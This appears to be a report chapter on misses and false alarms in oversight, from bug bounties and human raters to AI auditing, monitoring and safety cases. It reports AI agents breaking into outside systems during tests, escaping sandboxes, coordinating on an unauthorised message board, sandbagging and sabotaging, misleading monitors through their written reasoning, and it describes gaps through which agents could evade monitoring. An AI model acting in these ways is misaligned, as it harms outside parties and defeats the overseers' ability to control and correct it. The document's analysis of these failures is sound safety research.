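Security researchers face almost the opposite incentives. Many companies pay a reward, called a bounty, to outsiders who report flaws in their software. This attracts false alarms, so the platforms that handle the reports penalise researchers for them. HackerOne's *Reputation* describes one large platform's system, in which each researcher starts with 100 points and gains 7 for a valid report. Researchers lose 5 points for a report that the company closes as "not applicable" and 10 for spam, but none for an "informative" report. A bounty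 adds between 10 and 50 points, depending on its size. Researchers with few points can file only a limited number of reports.

By the earlier threshold formula, a researcher who cares only about points should file a report if the chance that it is valid is above the following levels:

| Points for a valid report | If an invalid report costs 5 | If it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (no bounty) | 42% | 59% |
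| 17 (smallest bounty) | 23% | 37% |
| 57 (largest bounty) | 8% | 15% |

This pattern is sensible because it encourages researchers to report a possible serious flaw even when they have doubts. The real thresholds are even lower, since some unsuccessful reports will be marked "informative" and carry no penalty.

HackerOne also calculates each researcher's Signal, which is their average points per report, excluding bounty points. HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* describes how a company can set a minimum Signal, based on the past 365 days. A researcher whose reports all turn out either valid or not applicable needs 42% of them to be valid to keep a Signal of 0, 50% for 1, and 67% for 3. These percentages are the same for trivial and catastrophic flaws. Suppose a researcher whose Signal is close to a company's minimum of 1 thinks there is a 30% chance that they have found a catastrophic flaw.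 The company would surely want to know, but reporting it would probably lower the researcher's Signal.

Researchers below a company's minimum Signal get three trial reports in total to use across all the companies whose minimum they don't meet. Once these run out, they must wait 90 days unless one of their reports proves valid. Some projects are stricter. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, introduced a minimum Signal of 1 after receiving more than 30 reports in about a month. According to Node.js's *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), newcomers without a Signal have been unable to report through HackerOne since 19 February 2026 and must contact the security team on Slack.

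These penalties probably suppress some true reports as well as false ones. HackerOne recommends a low minimum, or none, to companies that want as many researchers as possible looking for flaws. The number of true reports a company loses is hard to measure because nobody sees the ones that researchers decide not to file. HackerOne's older post *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements* found that 28% of reports were invalid and that 10% of hackers produced half of them. Blocking that 10% would remove many false alarms, but whether it would be worthwhile depends on how many real flaws the same people find. HackerOne could test this by randomly varying the minimum among willing companies and counting the serious flaws later found in other ways.

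Companies can also ask for better evidence. According to GitHub's *Raising the bar*, the company's bounty programme requires a working demonstration of the attack and treats a report that only describes what might happen as incomplete. A demonstration makes it much easier to tell real flaws from imaginary ones. It also takes skill and time, so a researcher who has found a real flaw but can't exploit it may give up.

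### Why curl stopped paying for bugs

Language models have made false reports much cheaper to produce. Suppose a valid report earns $1,000. If investigating and writing it up takes $200 worth of work, a researcher needs at least a 20% chance of success to break even. If a model does the work for $1, a chance of one in a thousand is enough. The researcher is then in a similar position to the bank in the crying-wolf model, which reports everything when reports cost too little.

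The free data-transfer program curl is built into billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* in July 2025 that only about 5% of the security reports curl had received that year had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. He classed about 20% as AI "slop". If three people spend half an hour on each report, they spend 30 person-hours for every real vulnerability.

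Stenberg first tried to discourage the false reports, according to LWN, a free-software news site. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat. Penalties deter only people with something to lose, and someone with a throwaway account has no reputation to protect. HackerOne's points have the same weakness, so they may discourage established researchers more than the people who send most of the worthless reports.

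The curl project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. It also moved its reporting to GitHub, which *curl security moves again* (2026) calls a mistake, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. From about March, people sent curl a large number of high-quality reports even though it no longer paid for them. Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were only after money, but AI models were also getting better at finding real flaws, so we can't tell how much difference the payments made.

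Penalising all use of AI would have been a poor solution. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (2026) quotes a news report saying that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted bug reports that had led to fixes.

### How developers score human raters

People paid to rate model outputs face penalties too. Employers commonly compare their ratings with those of other raters, or with known answers to planted items. When OpenAI hired raters to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it chose applicants partly by how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The chosen raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

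Scoring raters by how often they agree with the majority can teach them to keep quiet about subtle problems. Suppose three raters check an answer with a flaw that each has a 30% chance of noticing, independently of the others, and the employer treats the majority verdict as correct. If one rater notices the flaw and flags it, there is a 49% chance that neither of the others will, and her correct flag will count as an error. If she passes the answer, she will be marked wrong only if both of the others flag it, which happens 9% of the time, so saying nothing is safer for her record.

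Planted items avoid this problem because the employer scores raters against known answers. But if almost all the planted items are acceptable, a rater can still score well by rarely flagging anything. Developers publish little about how they score raters, so it isn't clear whether current practice encourages misses or false alarms. A developer could find out by scoring one group of raters by agreement and another on planted items, then comparing how many subtle flaws each group reports.

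### When the law punishes silence

Some reporting laws punish misses but not false alarms. US law requires online platforms that become aware of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. Since 2024, the largest platforms have faced fines of up to $850,000 for a first knowing failure to report, but no such fine for reporting an innocent picture by mistake.

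The centre received about 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Much of the fall came from a new way of combining reports about the same event, and the 2024 reports covered about 29.2 million separate incidents. The Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed police, platforms and the centre's staff for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024). It found that police were overwhelmed and struggled to tell which reports would lead them to a child in danger. An estimated 5 to 8% of reports led to an arrest.

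Many of the reports correctly identify illegal images but contain too little information to find a suspect, or concern an image that people shared in outrage or as a tasteless joke. So the figure doesn't mean that over 90% of the reports were false alarms. A report can be correct but of little use, like the "benign triggers" that security analysts complained about. The totals also don't show how much the threat of fines contributed, because platforms have their own reasons to look for and report such material.

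False alarms can still do serious harm. In 2022, *The New York Times* described two fathers who had photographed their young sons for a doctor. Google's systems flagged the pictures, and the police investigated both men and cleared them, but Google refused to restore their accounts. The error harmed the users rather than Google, so the company had little reason to raise its threshold for flagging pictures. Governments that fine AI developers only for failing to report incidents would give them a similar incentive to tolerate false alarms. Those governments could reduce the harm by asking for a severity rating and enough detail with each report.

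### Auditing agents

Developers now use AI agents to audit other models, and researchers score these agents much like a bounty programme with no penalty for invalid reports. In the *AuditBench* tests, an agent investigates a model with a planted behaviour, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and succeeds if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour is right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and 58% with the best extra tool. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so *AuditBench* can't measure how often the agent would accuse a normal one. If each successful run contained one correct guess, about 6% of the best setup's guesses were right. The true share may be higher, because the models could also have real faults that nobody planted.

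Wrong leads nevertheless reduced the agent's success. One tool altered models' internal activity to make them more honest, but the models often confessed to faults they didn't have. The agent wasted effort on these false confessions, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. False alarms during an investigation can thus cause misses, even if the final score doesn't penalise the false alarms themselves.

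Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports results for three agents. One investigated a model with a hidden goal and found the goal in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and combining the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%. Another designed tests for particular behaviours, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. A third held hundreds of conversations with each model and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It produced many suspicious transcripts for people to read, so its miss rate depends on how carefully they read them.

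Anthropic released a tool of this kind, Petri, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. An auditor model puts the target through simulated situations, and a judge model scores the transcripts for faults such as deception. The models under test can also raise false alarms. In Petri's simulations, some tried to report a fictional employer even for plainly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

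Average scores from an automated auditing tool can hide sabotage. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic without training them to conceal it. They then ran Petri, one such tool, on these models and two benign ones, producing about 2,100 transcripts. The summaries of individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage. But for two of the three saboteurs, the overall report omitted it and the average scores looked no worse than those of the benign models. A human auditor read the most suspicious transcripts and correctly identified all five models within two hours. The task was fairly easy because the saboteurs made no effort to hide, although the benign models were more erratic than Anthropic's released ones.

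### Auditing games with innocent models

Auditors did much worse against models built to deceive them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could spot a model that was sandbagging, or hiding its abilities during tests. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute trained five models. Two performed below their real ability unless the input contained a secret signal. The other three were benign, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms. A second team then had to find the sandbaggers.

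The table compares these games with Anthropic's saboteur exercise:

| Exercise | Bad models caught | Benign models accused |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging, practice game with simpler models | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Sandbagging, auditors can't train the models | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| The same models, auditors can train them | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Overt saboteurs, person with an auditing agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

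In the second row, the auditors said that only Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, was fit to deploy. The red team had trained it to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. The auditors also suspected Yew, a benign copy of a small model with extra layers that did nothing, because they knew its size and expected it to be more capable. There were too few models to estimate error rates reliably, but the results show that skilled auditors can miss a dangerous model and accuse every harmless one in the same exercise.

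The rules for winning also affected the probabilities the auditors reported. To win, they had to give each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each benign model no more than 50%. An auditor who thought the probability was 70% could not win by reporting 70%. In the second row, the auditors gave four of the models between 91% and 95%, and Taylor and colleagues think they probably exaggerated their confidence to improve their chances of winning. When the auditors later became less suspicious of two models, they put both at 49%, just under the limit. A score based on the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth would have rewarded honest estimates.

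Being allowed to train the models helped the auditors catch Cedar. Training on a single correct answer was enough to bring out its hidden ability. But the same method sometimes improved benign models too, and the auditors continued to suspect one of them because it gained 10 points on a science test. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they have detected any. If the training does little harm to models that aren't sandbagging, developers don't need to identify the ones that are.

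None of these exercises reproduced the pressure that distorted the audits in Gujarat. Their auditors gained credit for finding problems, and no company risked losing a product launch over the findings. A closer test would give two groups of auditors the same mixture of bad and benign models, but let the developer decide which auditors to rehire in only one of the groups.

### Red teams are paid to find misses

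Red teams usually look for attacks that get past a safeguard, so their results mostly concern misses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones auto mode would allow. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which then improved the checker, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo tested the new version on the shared attacks and on others Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

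The improvement extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied. On unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new one would catch 60 of those but miss about 18 others, for a total of about 78 misses.

Anthropic's account gives no false-alarm rate for this test, so the result can't show whether auto mode became better at recognising attacks or just stricter. A test on ordinary actions before and after the change would show which.

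Trajectory Labs also measured only successful attacks. It tried 72 attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against the latest Claude models without any permission checks, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The test was more informative about OpenAI's Auto-review, which cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% without checks to 5.8%, though OpenAI released a new version soon afterwards.

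Developers have good reason to pay mainly for misses, since users report wrongful blocks for free. But if a developer hears only from its red team, it will tend to make the checker stricter after every test. It could balance this by also paying testers for each harmless task that the checker wrongly blocks. That would be most useful for jailbreak classifiers, since a biologist whose legitimate question is refused may switch to another product instead of reporting the refusal.

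### The cost of raising a concern

Safety employees may also risk their jobs if they report problems in ways their employer dislikes. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

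The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public accounts don't settle who is right. A company can have good reason to punish the release of sensitive information, even by someone with a genuine safety concern. But other employees have to guess what led to the dismissals. If they think it was speaking frankly to an outside evaluator, they may tell evaluators less in future, whatever OpenAI intended. OpenAI could reduce that risk by stating exactly what staff may tell an evaluator without asking permission.

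## Incidents and outside reviews of AI companies' monitoring

Outside evaluators depend heavily on what a company tells them, because companies monitor their agents internally, and mostly after the agents have acted. Models flag suspicious transcripts, later filters discard some of the flags, and people review the rest. By then the company can limit the damage or prevent a repeat, but it can't stop the first attempt.

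### What published figures leave out

Developers test this kind of monitoring with synthetic attacks, which are invented transcripts of harmful things a misaligned model might do. GovAI found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had published anything about how well their monitoring works, and that outsiders couldn't judge it from those publications. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, but not how often those transcripts got through the later filters to a person.

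That omission can hide most of the misses. In this invented example, the published figure would be the 80% in the second row:

| Step | Bad transcripts that pass this step | Bad transcripts still in the process |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor covers this kind of work | 90% | 90% |
| The monitor flags the transcript | 80% | 72% |
| The flag survives the later filters | 70% | 50% |
| A reader recognises the problem | 90% | 45% |

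The published figure suggests a miss rate of 20%, but the whole process misses 55%. The filters matter especially at Anthropic, where people read about 50 of roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week. If the filters picked those 50 at random, a correctly flagged attack would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of being read. The filters surely do much better than chance, but GovAI found no published figure for how much better.

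GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report what share of their models' output they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. report what share of synthetic attacks reach human review;
3. report what share of those the reviewers escalate;
4. report how long it takes to detect an attack;
5. make synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they worry about.

Multiplying the first three figures gives a rough sensitivity for the whole process. But all five recommendations concern misses, and a company could improve its second figure just by sending more transcripts to human reviewers. Outsiders would therefore also need to know how many harmless transcripts the reviewers had to read.

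### A break-in that Anthropic's first search missed

In January 2026, Anthropic tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of information. The model accidentally knocked its target off the network, which made the task impossible. It tried to give up eight times, but the command didn't work. It then found a machine belonging to an outside party, took control of it with a password from a file, collected more credentials and read someone's personal information. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a setup error in the test environment had left a connection open.

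Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into another company. The review started two days after that disclosure and within a day found three other break-ins that Anthropic had missed, the earliest from April. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

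The January break-in was not among the three. According to Anthropic's later account, the company had used an AI agent to find the transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and the agent missed a set of them. Staff found this set in August while gathering transcripts for METR to examine. The scan missed the break-in because it never covered the January transcript, which is a failure at the first step in the table above.

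Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude read those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. At one minute per transcript, this would have taken one person about 77 working years. Because a model did the reading, Anthropic could let the first stage raise millions of false alarms to reduce the risk of a miss.

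The search found all four known incidents, which is a useful check on a small sample. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search. However, a model that breaks into an outside machine can hardly avoid leaving that machine's address in the transcript, which makes such break-ins easier to find.

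Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic can't be confident it would notice serious misbehaviour, since it learned of these incidents only because of events at OpenAI. Part of the explanation is that Anthropic monitored its agents more closely in everyday work than in tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. If the sample were 10%, even a perfect reviewer would miss an incident confined to one run 90% of the time.

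### Replaying the incidents

Anthropic later ran several of its overseers on the three incidents it had disclosed in July. In the first, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems ran it. In the second, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was close to that of its fictional target. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated organisation's systems.

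| Overseer | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| After-the-fact monitor | Flags about 1% of actions | Flags about 50% during the attack | Flags the incident |
| Auto mode | Blocks 66% of actions | Blocks 55% | Blocks 7% |
| Classifiers against cyber misuse | Flag over 40% of turns | Flag over 40% | Flag over 40% |

Anthropic concludes that the after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worries the company most. The monitor treated the attack as permitted because Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

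Removing the reasoning doesn't work in every case, though. The monitor caught the research model only because that model noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it in its reasoning. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing in that incident. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and accept a flag from either version. That would have caught all three incidents, but it would also add the false alarms of both versions.

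People at Anthropic made a mistake similar to the monitor's. In July they described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because Claude had said it was in a simulation. They later wrote that they shouldn't have made such strong claims on that basis. The transcript contained evidence that the systems were real. When they showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident on its own, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

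The classifiers' good results are less impressive than they look, because the classifiers would have blocked the exercise even if the model had stayed inside the test environment. They reacted within the first 7,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of the instructions, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers or auto mode in cybersecurity tests because they raise too many false alarms. The false alarms thus contributed indirectly to the misses, because overseers that could have stopped at least two of the three attacks weren't running.

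Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment. It reliably catches these incidents, as expected of a monitor built in response to them. Better evidence of its quality would be how it handles a different kind of escape and how often it interrupts legitimate tests.

Anthropic's pre-release audits hadn't warned of the problem either. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was a simulation or real. Once Anthropic added one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of the auditing tool's 150 runs. The tool actively tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower. But the result suggests the earlier audits missed the problem mainly because they had never put the model in this situation.

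### Poor work that no single transcript reveals

Some misbehaviour is hard to see even when someone reads the transcript closely. Anthropic's list of ways a model could cause a catastrophe, which Mowshowitz reproduces, begins with a model that holds back effort on safety research. Such a model need not take any forbidden action to produce worse work than it could, and researchers may rely on the results.

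This would be hard to monitor. Suppose a model could complete 20 of every 100 difficult coding tasks, but completes only 15 when the developer presents them as safety research. Of its 85 failures, only 5 are due to holding back. A monitor that flagged every failure would have a precision of about 6%. To flag only those 5, it would have to identify which of the failed tasks the model could have completed.

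Comparing many tasks is easier. If the developer presented about 900 such tasks as safety research and another 900 as ordinary work, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. The comparison could reveal a problem that a monitor misses when reading one transcript at a time, but it couldn't identify which tasks were affected.

A model might also keep signs of misbehaviour out of its written reasoning. OpenAI warns that models in GPT-6 Astra's class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, although it bases this warning mostly on tests in which it told the models to try. Across OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

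### Flags that people set aside

A correct flag still leads to a miss if people dismiss it. Anthropic found this problem in checks of its training environments, the sets of tasks and scoring rules on which it trains models. Human reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Some environments reward cheating, and Anthropic believes that these contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour.

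The reviewers were under pressure because, by the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and a person had to decide on each flag. During a month-long freeze that started in April, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in use and brought them back only after fixing them. If 10% of items are bad, a monitor with the same error rates as the one in the 1,000-transcript example would be right in about 82% of its flags, compared with 29% if only 1% are bad. A reviewer used to mostly false alarms could easily dismiss too many of those flags.

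Anthropic is now making flags harder to dismiss and trying to make them more precise. Stricter rules for dismissal should reduce misses but also keep more environments that have nothing wrong with them out of training. More precise flags should reduce both misses and false alarms.

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia for conversations about violence. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, employees debated whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police, because it judged that the conversations didn't show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. In February 2026, the user carried out a school shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge.

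The automated system worked in this case, and the miss came from the threshold that people applied afterwards. OpenAI has since told the Canadian government that it loosened its criteria, so a user no longer has to reveal a target, a method and a time before the company will contact the police. It said it would refer the same account under the new criteria.

This fits the prediction that a serious incident will lead to a threshold that flags more people. Whether the new threshold is better depends on how many harmless people it affects. If one in 1,000 of the users referred would otherwise have attacked someone, the police would investigate 999 others for each attacker. Many people would accept that to prevent a school shooting, but most of the harm would fall on the 999, and the news would cover few of their cases.

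The break-in that prompted Anthropic's search is harder to classify. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

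Bad luck can't explain why nobody stopped the attack. If a monitor had even a 1% chance of catching each of the 700 agents, independently of the others, it would have had a 99.9% chance of catching at least one. So either OpenAI wasn't monitoring these agents, or its monitors had a blind spot that covered nearly all of them, or the monitors flagged some agents but nobody acted in time. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and a lower threshold for flagging would help only with some blind spots.

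### Testing OpenAI's monitoring from inside

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes one search for such gaps. Rein works for METR and Kaufman for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent three weeks from 21 July examining OpenAI's monitoring as it stood up to that day, including during the attack on Hugging Face. They could read OpenAI's code and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. They mainly asked how much of the agents' work OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could switch off or evade the monitoring.

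The share of internal traffic eligible for monitoring depended on how the agents ran. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimate that 99.2% of internal traffic through Codex was eligible. For agents that used the Responses API, a more general interface, the estimate was roughly 75% to 94%, with considerable uncertainty in both directions. That estimate covered only models at least as strong as GPT-5.5.

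These percentages limit how much misbehaviour the whole system can catch. If a monitor catches 90% of the misbehaviour in the work it checks, and misbehaviour is equally common in monitored and unmonitored work, then the system catches 89% in Codex but only 68% to 85% through the other interface. A model that could identify the work OpenAI didn't monitor could misbehave only there, and the monitor would catch none of it.

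Rein and Kaufman also found several ways to get around the monitoring, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use, but the two evaluators haven't checked the fixes. The exercise doesn't show that an agent actually hid anything.

### What METR concluded about risk

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored them. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it very resistant to the companies' attempts to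 find it or shut it down.

METR's assessment of monitoring was mixed. It counts safeguards under "opportunity", so it thought an agent could plausibly get past them at first. It was reassured by the agents' limited ability to survive a determined response, but it expected that ability to grow substantially within months. Safety would then depend more on monitoring.

Limited capabilities also mattered in METR's October review of Anthropic. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from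 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026). Any figures that companies choose to publish may likewise make their monitoring look stronger than it is. However, the reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal version of the report.

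In an earlier review, from early 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more. METR partly relied on the lack of known major incidents, writing that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without one.

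By then, an early version of the same model had broken into an outsider's machine during a test, and neither METR nor Anthropic knew. This doesn't contradict what METR wrote about the released model. But in January nobody noticed the break-in, and a period without known incidents is reassuring only if somebody would probably have noticed one.

### Why incidents can't give the ratio

Nearly all the failures in this section are misses, but this doesn't show that overseers make more misses than false alarms. A miss that ends in a break-in or a shooting becomes news, while a false alarm in after-the-fact monitoring takes up some of a reviewer's time and the company has no reason to announce it.

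Suppose two monitors each read a million transcripts, 10 of which are bad, and each misses 2 of them. The first raises 100 false alarms and the second raises 50,000. They would have the same incident record, although about 7% of the first monitor's alarms would be correct, compared with less than 0.02% of the second's. False alarms tend to become public only when they hurt outsiders, such as the fathers whom Google's systems wrongly flagged.

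Known incidents also understate the number of misses. Anthropic found the four break-ins because it searched for them, which it did because of OpenAI. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another from its own testing of Mythos 5. The number of known incidents rose in the summer of 2026 partly because companies and evaluators were searching harder. A company that never searches can have no known incidents even if its monitors have missed some.

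The terms of outside reviews can hide more misses. The four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* could withdraw without any announcement and could remove private information about themselves. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with companies and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. Anthropic could veto the October review, although Jurkovic and colleagues report that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. METR has negotiated wider access for its investigation of the four break-ins, including permission for Anthropic's employees to share confidential information.

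Incidents still help show how an overseer fails. The Mythos 5 transcript showed that a model's own reasoning could mislead the monitor, and the company can now test as many variations of that failure as it likes. But measuring how often each kind of error happens requires planted transcripts and random checks of unflagged ones. If Anthropic also published how many of the flags its reviewers read turn out to be real problems, outsiders could calculate the precision of those flags, though not of the tens of thousands that nobody reads.

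## Which error does more damage to a safety case

METR's reviewers were judging a company's claim that its models posed little risk. A safety case is a more formal version of such a claim. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides it into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold.

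Misses usually do more damage to a safety case than false alarms, because most of its arguments depend on nobody having found a problem. A miss can lead a developer to release a dangerous system. False alarms can lead it to hold back or restrict a safe one, but they do the most damage when they cause misses.

### Arguments that depend on finding nothing

Clymer and colleagues compare an AI system to someone who might steal a diamond. The diamond could be safe because that person is an infant (inability), in jail (control) or honest (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service vouches for its safety (deference). The terms in parentheses are their names for the matching arguments about AI.

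| Argument | Claim | What the search must not have found |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system can't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | A way to make it perform dangerous tasks |
| Control | Safeguards would stop it | A way past the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | It would behave well even if it could do harm | A situation in which it misbehaves |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges it safe | A serious error or lie by the adviser |

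For an inability argument, a red team lists ways in which the system could do harm and designs safer substitute tasks, such as answering questions about biological weapons. The developer then trains the model on demonstrations of these tasks and checks that it still fails. One success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean the team used poor methods or the model hid what it could do. Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams "will inevitably miss threat vectors", so the developer has to argue that its team was about as good at finding them as the people who might misuse the system. The developer can also show a margin of safety. If the model fails even at much easier versions of the tasks, a trick the red team overlooked is less likely to matter.

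A control argument relies on safeguards, such as a watchdog model that reads an agent's output, and a red team tries to get past them. The argument depends directly on the watchdog's miss rate, because the agent continues whenever the watchdog doesn't raise an alarm.

A trustworthiness argument is harder to support because it has to cover every situation the system will meet. Some failures are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. A system that fails once in 100,000 uses would pass all of 10,000 random tests 90% of the time, but would fail about 100 times in ten million uses.

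According to *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), developers relied largely on inability arguments in 2024. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down the table as models become more capable. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), an early case about models' behaviour, concluded that the risk of the models' own misaligned actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. When METR reviewed a later report of this kind, on Claude Opus 4.6, it disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results.

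In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to safety cases that present a system as safe because its developer can't find problems with it. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that testing is only one part of the argument for their safety. If an AI developer could show, for example, that it had changed a model's training to limit what the model knows about weapons, its safety case would depend less on tests, though it would still need them to find out whether the change had worked.

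Feakins and colleagues also disagree with Clymer and colleagues about how to find what a safety case has overlooked. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators also review a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. Whatever the format, someone needs a reason to look for misses, because a developer writing a case for its own product has an obvious incentive not to look.

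### What silence is worth

Suppose an overseer examines a model once and either flags it or stays silent. By Bayes' rule, silence divides the odds that the model is dangerous by

(1 − false-alarm rate) / miss rate,

and a flag multiplies the odds by

sensitivity / false-alarm rate.

| Overseer | Silence divides the odds by | A flag multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 20% misses, 2% false alarms | 4.9 | 40 |
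| 10% misses, 2% false alarms | 9.8 | 45 |
| 20% misses, 1% false alarms | 5.0 | 80 |

A safety case relies mostly on the absence of flags as evidence that a system is safe. Halving the miss rate doubles the strength of that evidence. Halving the false-alarm rate hardly changes it, though it doubles the strength of a flag as evidence of a problem. Misses therefore weaken a safety case more than false alarms do.

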